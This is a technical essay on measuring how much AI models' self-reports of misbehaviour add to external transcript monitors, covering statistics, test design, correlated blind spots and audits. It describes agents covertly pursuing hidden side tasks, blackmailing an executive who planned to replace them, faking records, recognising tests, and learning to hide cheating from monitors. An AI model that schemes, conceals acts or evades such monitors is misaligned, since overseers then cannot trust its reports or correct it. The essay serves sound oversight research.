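Before the test, the developer should list the kinds of misbehaviour and the grades of severity, and set a minimum number of cases for each combination. Outside reviewers should assign the grades, because no model in Golchin and Wetter's tests rated its own conduct as high in severity. Three kinds and two grades, for example, make six groups. To show a sensitivity above 90% in each group, the developer needs at least 29 cases per group, or 174 in all, and the model must admit to every case. If a group has only five cases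 and the model admits to all five, its sensitivity could still be as low as 55%. Within each group, the developer should also keep the results for prompted, trained and naturally occurring misbehaviour separate, because good results on one may not carry over to another.

The benign sessions should include both ordinary work and hard cases that resemble misbehaviour. Evaluators should report a separate false-alarm rate for each, because hard cases can sharply reduce precision. Pairing each bad session with an acceptable attempt at the same task is one way to get hard cases. If the test uses a model trained to have a hidden aim, evaluators should also put the same questions to the model from before that training, to check for false confessions.

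Reviewers should label each session without seeing the model's report. If the report is the answer to a separate question at the end of the session, the developer can easily remove the question and answer from the transcript. If the alarm comes from the agent's final message, the reviewer can record a verdict on the actions before reading the message. If the misbehaviour is a misleading message, the reviewer has to read it, but can compare its claims with the log without knowing whether the monitor raised an alarm. Sessions on which reviewers disagree should stay in the study, and the developer can calculate the results twice, counting those sessions first as bad and then as benign.

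Each new version of the model needs a new test. The benign sessions are easy to rerun, but the bad cases take more work. Smith and colleagues warn that a test built for one model may not be valid for another, because the other model may respond quite differently to the same prompts. A new version may no longer misbehave in the old scenarios, or may recognise them as tests. A simple way to check whether the prompts look like tests is to ask the model who would be most likely to write them. When Smith and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it very often guessed AI safety researchers or AI engineers for the test prompts, but rarely did so for prompts from real users.

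## When a noisy self-report adds something to other monitors

Most developers who ask a model about its conduct will already have an external monitor checking its transcripts. How accurate the self-report is on its own matters less than how many bad sessions it catches that the monitor misses, and how many extra false alarms it raises. So a report too noisy to use alone can still be worth adding, and a fairly accurate one may add nothing if it flags only sessions the monitor already catches.

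In this example, 100 of one million sessions are bad. An external monitor with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% raises 70 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A self-report has the same false-alarm rate but a sensitivity of 40%. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the sessions divide as follows.

| Alarm from | Bad sessions | Benign sessions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
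| Both monitors | 28 | 1 | 97% |
| External monitor only | 42 | 999 | 4.0% |
| Self-report only | 12 | 999 | 1.2% |
| Neither | 18 | 997,901 | 0.002% |

### An alarm if either monitor fires

If an alarm from either monitor triggers a review, adding the self-report catches 12 more cases and raises about 1,000 more false alarms, or about 83 per catch. By the rule given earlier, it is worth adding if missing a case is worse than doing about 83 extra reviews. The self-report's own precision is 3.8%, but only 1.2% of the alarms it adds are true, because 28 of its 40 true alarms come from sessions that the external monitor had already flagged.

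Adding the self-report lowers the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 700 to 410, so each alarm is weaker evidence of misbehaviour. But it also lowers the ratio for silence from 0.30 to 0.18, so silence is stronger evidence of good conduct. Neither option is better on both ratios, so the ratios alone don't show whether to add the self-report. For such cases, Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, recommend counting the extra true and false positives.

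The count of 12 assumes that the self-report and the external monitor catch cases independently. The self-report adds no catches if it flags only cases the external monitor also catches, and 30 if it flags every case the external monitor misses, with 33 false alarms per added catch. Sensitivities of 70% and 40% are compatible with any number from 0 to 30, so testing each monitor separately cannot show whether combining them is worthwhile.

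Under this rule, the combined false-alarm rate cannot exceed the sum of the two monitors' separate rates, as *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes, so here it is at most 0.2%. The rate is lower if both monitors tend to flag the same benign sessions.

### Lowering the other monitor's threshold instead

A developer who can tolerate 1,000 more false alarms could instead lower the external monitor's threshold. If the monitor's scores fit the equal-spread model, its *d*′ is about 3.61. Doubling its false-alarm rate to 0.2% then raises its sensitivity from 70% to 77%, which adds 7 catches, with about 144 more false alarms for each.

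The self-report is therefore the better choice if it catches more than 7 (about 23%) of the 30 sessions the external monitor misses. Its average sensitivity is 40%, so it can do somewhat worse than average on those sessions and still be the better choice, but not much worse. The comparison also depends on why the external monitor misses them. Lowering its threshold will catch many of them if they score just below it. If they look like ordinary work, a lower threshold will mostly flag benign sessions, and a different source of information is more valuable.

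### An alarm only if both fire

Requiring both monitors to flag a session catches 28 cases of misbehaviour and raises about one false alarm, if their errors are independent. This misses 42 cases that the external monitor alone would catch, but avoids about 1,000 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed case is less harmful than about 24 unnecessary reviews, which will rarely be true of serious misbehaviour. The rule makes more sense for triggering an automatic response, such as suspending an agent before anyone has looked at the session, because a false alarm then interrupts someone's work. The developer also needs to question the model only in the 1,070 sessions that the external monitor flagged, instead of in all million.

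The figure of one false alarm can rise sharply if the monitors tend to err on the same sessions. Suppose that 5,000 of the benign sessions contain a confusing instruction, and that each monitor wrongly flags a fifth of those sessions and no others. Each monitor still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But even if they err independently within the confusing sessions, both flag 200 of them, and the precision of a rule that requires both alarms falls from 97% to 12%. The same overlap would hardly affect a rule that requires only one alarm.

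*Methods for Assessing Improvement in Specificity when a Biomarker is Combined* (2009) evaluates rules of this kind by the shares of the first test's true positives and false positives that the second test confirms. In the example, the self-report confirms 40% of the true alarms and either 0.1% or 20% of the false ones. Both shares involve only sessions that the external monitor flagged, so a developer can estimate them from alarms that reviewers have already checked, without looking for missed cases.

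### Sorting sessions for review

Reviewers can also use self-reports to choose which sessions to read first. If 1 in 10,000 sessions contains misbehaviour, a reviewer reading at random has to read about 10,000 sessions to find one. If 1% of the model's admissions are true, a reviewer reading only the sessions in which it admits misbehaviour has to read about 100. At ten minutes per session, this reduces the work for each bad session found from nearly 1,700 hours to about 17.

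Most teams will want to know whether the self-report improves the order in which they review sessions. Suppose the reviewers in the example can read only 500 of the million sessions.

| Which 500 sessions reviewers read | Bad sessions found |
|---|---|
| Random sessions | 0.05 on average |
| The external monitor's alarms, in random order | 33 |
| The external monitor's alarms, starting with those where the model also reported misbehaviour | 47 |
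| The sessions with the highest external scores | 61 |
| The sessions with the highest combined scores | 75 |

The last two rows assume graded external scores that fit the equal-spread model. If the external monitor has such scores, using them improves the order more than adding a yes/no self-report does. But the self-report adds 14 catches with no extra reviews, whether or not those scores are used.

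If the errors are independent, the combined score is the likelihood ratio of the external score multiplied by that of the self-report. An admission has a ratio of 400 and a denial a ratio of 0.6. In this example, an admission moves a session up the queue as much as raising its external score by 1.8 standard deviations. Reviewers would read a session with an admission if its external score was at least about 1.6 standard deviations above the benign average, compared with about 3.4 for a session without one.

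If the errors aren't independent, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice. One remedy is to fit a logistic regression, which estimates how much each result adds once the other is known. The standard form generally requires results from every test on every case, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024).

Starting with the sessions that both monitors flagged helps even if the monitors share some false alarms. If they share 200, a reviewer who reads in this order still finds 42 bad sessions, compared with 33 in random order. Sorting this way helps whenever the model is more likely to report misbehaviour when the external alarm is true than when it is false.

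### What it costs to check a report

We have so far assumed that every alarm takes the same time to review, but some self-reports are much quicker to check. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.93 from an external monitor learns only that something in the session looked suspicious. If the agent reports that it changed a particular test file to make the test pass, the reviewer can check that claim against the log in a minute or two.

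Suppose an ordinary alarm takes ten minutes to check and a specific self-report takes two. Checking the false alarms that the self-report adds then takes as long as 200 ordinary reviews instead of 1,000, or about 17 per extra catch instead of 83. Even if the self-report caught only 2 of the 30 sessions that the external monitor missed, it would take less review time per catch than lowering the external monitor's threshold.

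The developer gets this saving only by asking for details a reviewer can check, such as the file or command involved. Golchin and Wetter's reporting tools did this by requiring an exact quotation as evidence. An admission like "I may have been too eager to please the user" could take longer to assess than an ordinary alarm, because a reviewer couldn't check it against the logs. Asking for details may also raise the false-alarm rate, as it did when Yang and colleagues' external monitors looked for safety violations.

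Denials take longer to check than admissions. To confirm that a model did nothing wrong, a reviewer has to read the whole session, just as if the model had said nothing. The reviewer can quickly check some specific claims in a denial, such as that all 40 tests ran, but not the claim that nothing else went wrong. Quick checks can therefore make noisy admissions practical to use, but they don't make clean reports more trustworthy.

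A partial confession can also mislead a reviewer. If a model reports skipping a formatting step but not deleting a backup, a reviewer who confirms the skipped step and closes the case will miss the deletion. It is best to use the quick check to dismiss false admissions, and to read the full session when an admission proves true.

### Agents trained to report their own scheming

The report_scheming experiment provides the best direct evidence on what self-reports add to external monitors. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to call a reporting tool whenever the models covertly misbehaved. They first gave agents tasks in 45 artificial environments and instructed them to pursue a hidden side task as well. A labeller with access to the full instructions then marked every action that served the side task, and Lee and colleagues inserted a call to the tool next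 to each one. After filtering, they had about 400 pairs of contrasting transcripts per model for fine-tuning.

Language models tend to continue patterns they have learned. The researchers wanted the models to follow a covert act with a report out of habit, so that it would be hard to do one without the other. They were not trying to make the models more honest or to change their goals.

Lee and colleagues tested in 15 new environments that involved writing code, administering computer systems and doing simulated office work. Their main measure is the share of runs in which the attack succeeds and nothing detects it.

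| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 attacked about as successfully after the training as before, so the drop came from detection. If its success rate stayed at 56%, it reported about 89% of its successful attacks.

The strong external monitor was GPT-4.1 reading the agent's output, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of benign runs. It missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the self-reports caught. If the model reports 89 of every 100 successful attacks, roughly 34 to 41 of those are attacks the monitor missed. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million sessions, and Lee and colleagues note that deployed systems usually allow a lower rate. With a stricter threshold, the monitor would miss at least as many attacks,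 so the self-reports would add at least as many catches.

Lowering the threshold would have been a poor substitute, because the monitor rated many successful attacks as less suspicious than the median honest run. It missed some attacks even at a threshold that flagged more than half of the honest runs. Training the monitor on the same transcripts as the agent did not eliminate the problem.

The two methods also did well on different tasks. Self-reports tended to do better when no single step looked suspicious, as when an agent hid a backdoor in generated code or repeatedly chose expensive flights. The monitor did as well or better when a single command, such as one that downloaded malware, revealed the attack. When the researchers optimised prompts against the defences, self-reports and monitoring became less effective, and the combination held up best.

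Lee and colleagues observed false-alarm rates near zero on benign runs, but even small differences in that rate matter a great deal. With 34 extra catches per million sessions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 30 false alarms per extra catch, and a rate of 1% would mean almost 300.

Another limitation is that most of the tested attacks followed an instruction to misbehave, as in the training. To test misbehaviour without such an instruction, the researchers had the agent manage a company's email, where it discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. It could then blackmail him, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. The trained agents also reported themselves in this test, and more training examples made the method more effective. That is encouraging, but the training never gave the model a reason to avoid the reporting tool, and a model with such a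 reason might behave differently.

### Why separate checks fail together

Software engineers once relied on independence, a convenient assumption, to make programs more reliable. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the result that most versions produce. If the versions fail independently, two will very rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were instructed not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show a threat requiring an interceptor missile. The researchers then ran every version on one million random test cases. Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results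 in 99% of cases.

But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared faults were understandable mistakes about geometry or arithmetic. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers.

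Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others. It also shows only that the benefit of using several versions can be smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that there is no benefit.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this can happen even if the programmers have no contact. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input *x*. The chance that two randomly chosen versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

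$$(\text{average of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The first term is the joint failure rate if the versions failed independently. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than that. If one version has failed, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

For two different kinds of monitor, let *a* and *b* be their chances of missing a particular bad session. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by different methods, and the same reasoning gives

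$$P(\text{both miss}) = (\text{average of } a)(\text{average of } b) + \text{covariance of } a \text{ and } b$$

The covariance is positive if the same bad sessions are hard for each monitor to detect. Suppose half of the 100 bad sessions in the running example are careless shortcuts and half are concealed acts.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Sessions | External monitor misses | Self-report misses | Both miss |
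|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless shortcuts | 50 | 10% | 40% | 2 |
| Concealed acts | 50 | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| All | 100 | 30% | 60% | 22 |

The external monitor's overall sensitivity is still 70% and the self-report's is still 40%, and their errors are independent within each kind. But together they miss 22 sessions instead of 18, so the self-report adds 8 catches instead of 12, with about 125 false alarms for each added catch. The self-report catches only 27% of the sessions that the external monitor misses, just above the 23% it needs to be better than lowering the external monitor's threshold. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where positive dependence makes the second test less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed.

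If the self-report instead missed 80% of the careless shortcuts and 40% of the concealed acts, the covariance would be negative. Only 14 sessions would then get past both monitors, and the self-report would catch 16 that the other monitor missed.

Repeating the same test can be particularly unhelpful. Fanshawe and colleagues use data on patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of 10 cancers, and the second missed the same one. Counting a positive result on either test therefore left sensitivity at 90%, rather than the 99% expected if errors were independent, while 48 more healthy patients tested positive. Ten cancers are too few to measure sensitivity well, but the example shows how a second test can add false alarms without detecting any more cancers.

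Combining different detection methods can help when each catches faults that the other tends to miss. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment in which students looked for 16 planted faults in two railway signalling programs, either by reading the code or by testing it. For one class of faults, readers missed 70% and testers missed 29%. For the rest, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%.

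The researchers calculated from the results for individual faults that two rounds of reading would leave 24% of the faults undetected, but one round of reading and one of testing would leave only 19%, even though testing was the weaker method overall. In one program the combination did better than it would have if the two methods detected faults independently, and in the other slightly worse. A self-report with a sensitivity of 40% could likewise add more to an external monitor than a second external monitor with a sensitivity of 70%, if the second monitor resembles the first.

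### Why self-reports and external monitors may share blind spots

A self-report and an external monitor often come from the same model or closely related ones. If the agent doesn't classify skipping a check as breaking the rules, it won't report the skipped check, and another copy of the model reading the transcript probably won't flag it either.

Using a model from a different company as a monitor may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. When a model judged other models' answers, it also overrated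 models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

This study is indirect evidence about monitors. It mainly measures whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two monitors that miss the same session always give the same wrong answer, "nothing happened", so the measure that matters is how often both are wrong about the same session. The study does suggest that different models share misconceptions, which could lead them to misjudge the same conduct.

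A vote among several models does not remove the mistakes they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote couldn't identify which. Monitoring has an advantage here because a reviewer can investigate an alarm that only one monitor raised. The obstacle is the work of investigating all the false alarms.

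The self-report and the external monitor may also rely on the same misleading evidence. If an agent's final message falsely reports that every test passed, an external monitor that relies on the message will repeat the mistake. A monitor that compares the message with the log is less likely to. If an external monitor reads the model's admission before giving its verdict, agreement between the two means little because the verdict is no longer separate evidence.

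Deliberate concealment is probably the most serious reason both monitors would miss the same act. An agent that wants to hide an act has reason to make it look ordinary in the transcript and to deny it afterwards. Agents that look into faking their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face attack, seem unlikely to confess when asked. An agent that makes a careless mistake has no such reason to hide it. A test made up mostly of careless mistakes could therefore make the two monitors look complementary even if both miss the same acts of sabotage.

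Training could make self-reports more likely to miss the same acts that other monitors miss. A judge can reward a confession it can verify, but it can't penalise a false denial if it hasn't found the fault. Training then puts the least pressure on a model to admit to acts that external monitors can't detect, which are the ones self-reports are most needed to catch. Planting faults that the judge knows about could reduce the problem, but the model would still have to generalise from those to faults that nobody planned.

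There are also reasons to expect self-reports and external monitors to miss different misbehaviour. A model may be able to report why it chose an expensive flight, while an external monitor has access only to a booking that looks normal. But an external monitor doesn't depend on the model reporting honestly. The report_scheming results fit this pattern and suggest that self-reports are most useful when the evidence of misbehaviour lies in the agent's purpose rather than in any single action.

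### Measuring the overlap

To find out what a self-report adds, a developer has to run both monitors on the same sessions and publish the joint results as well as each monitor's sensitivity. The important cases are the bad sessions that the external monitor misses. If it misses 30 of 100 constructed cases and the self-report catches 12 of those 30, the self-report's sensitivity on the missed cases is 40%, with an exact 95% interval of 23% to 59%. In the example's million sessions, that interval corresponds to between 7 and 18 extra catches. The lower figure is no better than the developer could get by lowering the external monitor's threshold.

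Adding cases that the external monitor catches easily does not narrow this interval. A developer can instead run the external monitor first and question the model only about the cases the monitor missed, which gives a narrower interval for the same number of questions.

Shared false alarms are easier to measure. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the self-report should falsely flag one of every 1,000 sessions that the external monitor falsely flags. If it falsely flags 20, their errors share a cause, and requiring both monitors to fire will produce about 20 times as many false alarms as expected. Reading those 20 sessions may show the cause.

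Even a modest number of extra catches may justify the self-report for an auditor with time to follow up weak leads, in line with the "weak hope" of Cooney and colleagues. The same catches do little to support a claim that no sabotage has occurred. In the example with careless and concealed acts, adding the self-report reduces missed careless shortcuts from 5 to 2, but missed concealed acts only from 25 to 20.

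## Checking the monitor's accuracy once it is in use

Reviewers learn a monitor's precision by investigating its alarms, but they don't learn how much misbehaviour it misses, because nobody reads the sessions it doesn't flag. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter that removed online comments containing any of ten keywords. The filter's overall accuracy was nearly 95%. Of the comments it removed, 58% were toxic, which a check of a small random sample of them would have shown. But it caught only 33% of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments in the collection, and measuring that required labels for comments it had left alone.

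### Auditing the silent sessions

Reading a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm is a poor way to estimate how many bad sessions the monitor misses when misses are rare. In the working example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% misses 10 of the 100 bad sessions, and those 10 are among about 990,000 sessions that raised no alarm. A random audit of 2,000 of these has about a 2% chance of including even one miss. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, a sample would have to contain about 100 of them, but only 10 exist.

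Reviewers can do better by sampling more heavily from sessions that an external monitor scores as suspicious. For example, out of one million silent sessions, they might read 1,000 of the 10,000 most suspicious and 990 of the other 990,000.

| Silent sessions | Number | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 30 | about 78 |
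| All others | 990,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 | about 3,000 |

If the monitor raised 90 true alarms over the same period, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 90 out of 120, or 75%. But if 3,000 more misses are hidden among the ordinary-looking sessions, its sensitivity is about 3%. Reading more suspicious sessions can't rule this out. To lower the upper bound on hidden misses from 3,000 to 300, reviewers would have to read 9,900 of the ordinary-looking sessions without finding a miss, which would take 1,650 hours at ten minutes each.

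A single miss among those 990 sessions would represent 1,000 misses, so the estimated sensitivity would fall from 75% to 8%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a cervical cancer study of 435 people in which one missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity from 100% to 70%.

An audit that counts every miss equally overstates the monitor's sensitivity, as it would in a validation study. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used language models to scan agents' transcripts for flaws in the tests the agents were taking. People then checked a sample that deliberately included many flagged transcripts. One scanner had caught 14 of the 20 ambiguous answer formats that these reviewers confirmed, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. After weighting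 to correct for the extra flagged transcripts, the estimate was 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

A weighted audit can give an unbiased estimate even with a poor external monitor, because a person still decides each case, though a poor monitor does waste reviewers' time. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the best ways of dividing up the comments needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

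Using scores to choose which cases to label can help more when errors are rarer and the scores are informative. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that divides cases into groups and then favours those with suspicious scores within each group. With 100 labels, this cut the mean squared error about ninefold on a digit-recognition task where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time. On a breast cancer dataset where the scores were a poor guide to errors, favouring high scores without first forming groups did slightly worse than random sampling. The same problem could arise in an audit of self-reports, since an agent that hides an act from the user may also make it look ordinary to the external monitor.

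Reviewers also miss some misbehaviour. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts if the grader never misses a flaw, but 119 if the grader misses half. If reviewers recognise only half of the misbehaviour they read, the estimate of 30 misses in the table doubles to 60, and the bound of 3,000 doubles to 6,000.

### Planting test sessions

A developer can plant sessions that contain known misbehaviour instead of searching for rare misses. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The share of these inserted images that security officers notice is an estimate of their sensitivity.

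Planting test cases is harder for self-reports, because the model has to misbehave before it has anything to report. The developer can mix tasks that can't be solved honestly into ordinary work, but the model might not cheat on them. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the official solutions, the agents often ignored them and attempted the task in good faith, even when they ended up failing. The developer should therefore measure sensitivity only on sessions where the log shows that the agent cheated.

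A test with planted misbehaviour measures a monitor's accuracy only on the kind of misbehaviour planted. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records agents' work, removed all 14 passwords and other credentials planted in a test. But the developers had shaped them to match the system's own rules, so the test could not show how many real credentials those rules would miss. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) similarly tests each of its security rules on a log line built from the rule's own keyword, but claims only that this confirms the software is running. Such a check is also useful for a self-report monitor, because the monitor would raise no alarms if it were broken or if the model were behaving well.

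A model that recognises planted sessions can bias the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose it reports 95% of its misbehaviour in sessions it identifies as tests and 40% in other sessions. If it recognises half of the planted sessions, its measured sensitivity is 67.5%, although its sensitivity in real work is 40%. The estimate could also be too low, if the model reports less of its misbehaviour in sessions it identifies as tests.

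Making the planted sessions more realistic helps, but only up to a point. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models may inevitably recognise some tests, because many of the risks worth testing arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do. A model given such a task could reasonably infer that it is a test. Airports have had trouble with realism even when faking only an X-ray image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that projected threats sometimes contain visible artefacts or appear in implausible situations. If the model can easily tell planted sessions from real ones when asked, the measured sensitivity deserves little trust.

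Planted sessions are better for detecting a change in sensitivity than for measuring its level, provided that the model recognises them as planted about as often as before. Suppose a developer uses 20 a week and investigates whenever the model fails to report five or more. If sensitivity on these sessions stays at 90%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 4% of weeks. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the developer has about a 95% chance of detecting the drop within a week.

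### Comparing what two channels find

Two monitors that run on the same traffic provide another estimate of the misses. Suppose that reviewers confirm 60 cases found by an external monitor and 40 found through self-reports, and that 30 cases are in both groups. The model admitted 30 of the external monitor's 60 cases, so its sensitivity seems to be about 50%. If the 40 cases it admitted are half of the total, the total is 80:

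$$N = \frac{60 \times 40}{30} = 80$$

Together, the two channels found 70 different cases, which leaves about 10 that both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count unreported illness. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version with a small correction, which gives an estimated total of 79.7 cases here. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* found that routine telephone surveillance in one Italian region had picked up only about 14% of cases.

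The formula requires every case counted to be real, so reviewers must check the alarms before applying it. If each monitor also raised 1,000 false alarms and they had only one of these in common, applying the formula to the unchecked alarms would give an estimate of about 35,600 cases.

The estimate also assumes that cases found by one channel are no easier than the rest for the other channel to find. The same counts could come from 100 cases, half of them easy to find and half hard.

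| Cases | Total | External monitor finds | Self-reports find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

The channels are independent within each row, but both do better on the easy cases. The formula still gives 80, which implies that 10 cases escaped both channels, although the true number is 30. Another 200 acts of sabotage that neither channel could detect would not change the counts or the estimate.

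Disease registers often depend on one another in this way. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the hospital staff who record a diagnosis often also notify the other registers. It recommends at least three sources, because with only two, you can't tell whether they depend on each other. For an agent, the third source might be complaints from users or a log kept by the systems the agent works on. Cases that leave no trace in any of the three would still be missing from the estimate.

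OpenAI's statement that its internal monitor flagged everything employees had reported is a comparison of this kind. If every employee report is also in the monitor's list, the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which Tarre's account does not give. Ten reports, all flagged, would support a sensitivity of at least 74%, and 30 would support at least 90%, but only for the kind of misbehaviour that employees notice. An agent that openly fights an access restriction is easy for both an employee and a monitor to spot. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of disease notification in Belgium, warns that this kind of dependence between sources makes a reporting system look more complete than it is.

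OpenAI also says its monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. That is better evidence about concealed acts than the employee reports are, although OpenAI acknowledges that the test was easier in several ways than monitoring real work.

### What zero alarms can show

Suppose that a monitor covers ten million sessions and never raises an alarm. If misbehaviour occurs at rate *p* and the monitor has sensitivity *s*, the rule of three limits the product *ps* to about 3 in ten million. The limit on misbehaviour itself is therefore

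$$p < \frac{3}{10{,}000{,}000 \times s}$$

| Sensitivity to this behaviour | Highest base rate consistent with zero alarms |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0% | no limit |

More sessions lower every limit except the last. If a model would never admit to a certain kind of sabotage, even ten billion sessions without an admission would provide no evidence of how often it commits that sabotage.

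Partial doubt about the monitor also limits how much a developer can learn from an absence of alarms. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the monitor can't detect scheming at all. Even if scheming were common, there would be at least a 20% chance of seeing no alarms. Zero alarms can therefore reduce the odds of common scheming by at most a factor of five, however long the monitor runs. To reduce the odds further, the developer needs evidence that the monitor would have detected scheming if it were common.

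A self-report monitor that never raises an alarm, even a false one, may not be working. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, ten million benign sessions would produce about 1,000 alarms. If there are none, the threshold may be too strict, the software may have stopped passing reports on, or the model may always be giving the same answer.

The limit also applies only to monitored sessions. OpenAI had no alerts at the highest severity, but it says that up to 0.1% of its traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, is not monitored. That could be 20,000 sessions in every 20 million. If agents misbehave more in unusual set-ups, or if someone chooses these set-ups to avoid the monitor, the unmonitored sessions are more likely than the monitored ones to contain misbehaviour.

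### New models and new tasks

Changing the model can affect both how often misbehaviour occurs and how well the monitor detects it. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, some models never cheated while others usually did. Adding one sentence stopped the cheating, so a small edit to a system prompt can make an old base rate useless.

A monitor that worked well on old tasks can make mistakes on new ones. Mohl and colleagues developed their scanners without any conversations between an agent and a customer. They then tried the scanners on such conversations. In one, an AI playing the customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the customer service agent answered. GPT-5.4 misinterpreted the answer as a leak of information that the AI was supposed to look up. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions, interpreted the conversation correctly. A self-report question written for coding might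 cause similar mistakes in customer service, where "Did you go beyond your instructions?" has a less obvious answer.

The number of alarms is a poor guide to such changes. If true alarms fall from 90 to 45 a month, the model may be misbehaving half as often or reporting half as much of its misbehaviour. It can help to measure what share of the external monitor's confirmed cases the model also reports. That share does not depend directly on how often the model misbehaves, though it can shift if the kinds of misbehaviour change.

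### Reviewers who stop taking alarms seriously

A true alarm is useless if nobody acts on it, which may happen when reviewers have too many alarms to read. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the security operations of a large cloud provider. Rules that matched known attack signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. For analysts who could handle only 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1% of the attacks.

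Reviewers with enough time may still become careless. People searching for a target tend to miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tests whether adding artificial targets, and telling searchers how they did, counteracts this effect. It compares the method to threat image projection, which airports also use to check their staff. In the United States, an officer whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must take remedial training. These findings concern people searching images rather than reading transcripts, but a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false confessions in a row seems likely to read the next one less carefully.

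Careless reviewing also makes the monitor's records less accurate. In the working example, about 10,000 alarms include 90 true ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 of those, the monitor and reviewers together catch 60% of misbehaviour instead of 90%. The recorded precision also falls from 0.9% to 0.6%, which makes the alarms seem even less worth reading than they are.

Having a second person reread dismissed alarms would reveal this slowly, because a random sample of 500 would include only one or two of the 30. Planting alarms is faster. If the developer adds 50 realistic admissions of misbehaviour to the queue and reviewers dismiss about 17, the developer can see the problem directly. Reviewers should know that some alarms are planted but not which ones, and the developer must remove the planted alarms before calculating precision.

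### Reports that dry up when training penalises them

A developer who discovers misbehaviour through a self-report will want to train it away. If the training penalises sessions in which the model reports misbehaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by reporting less of what it does wrong. Ozer and Nti cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning.

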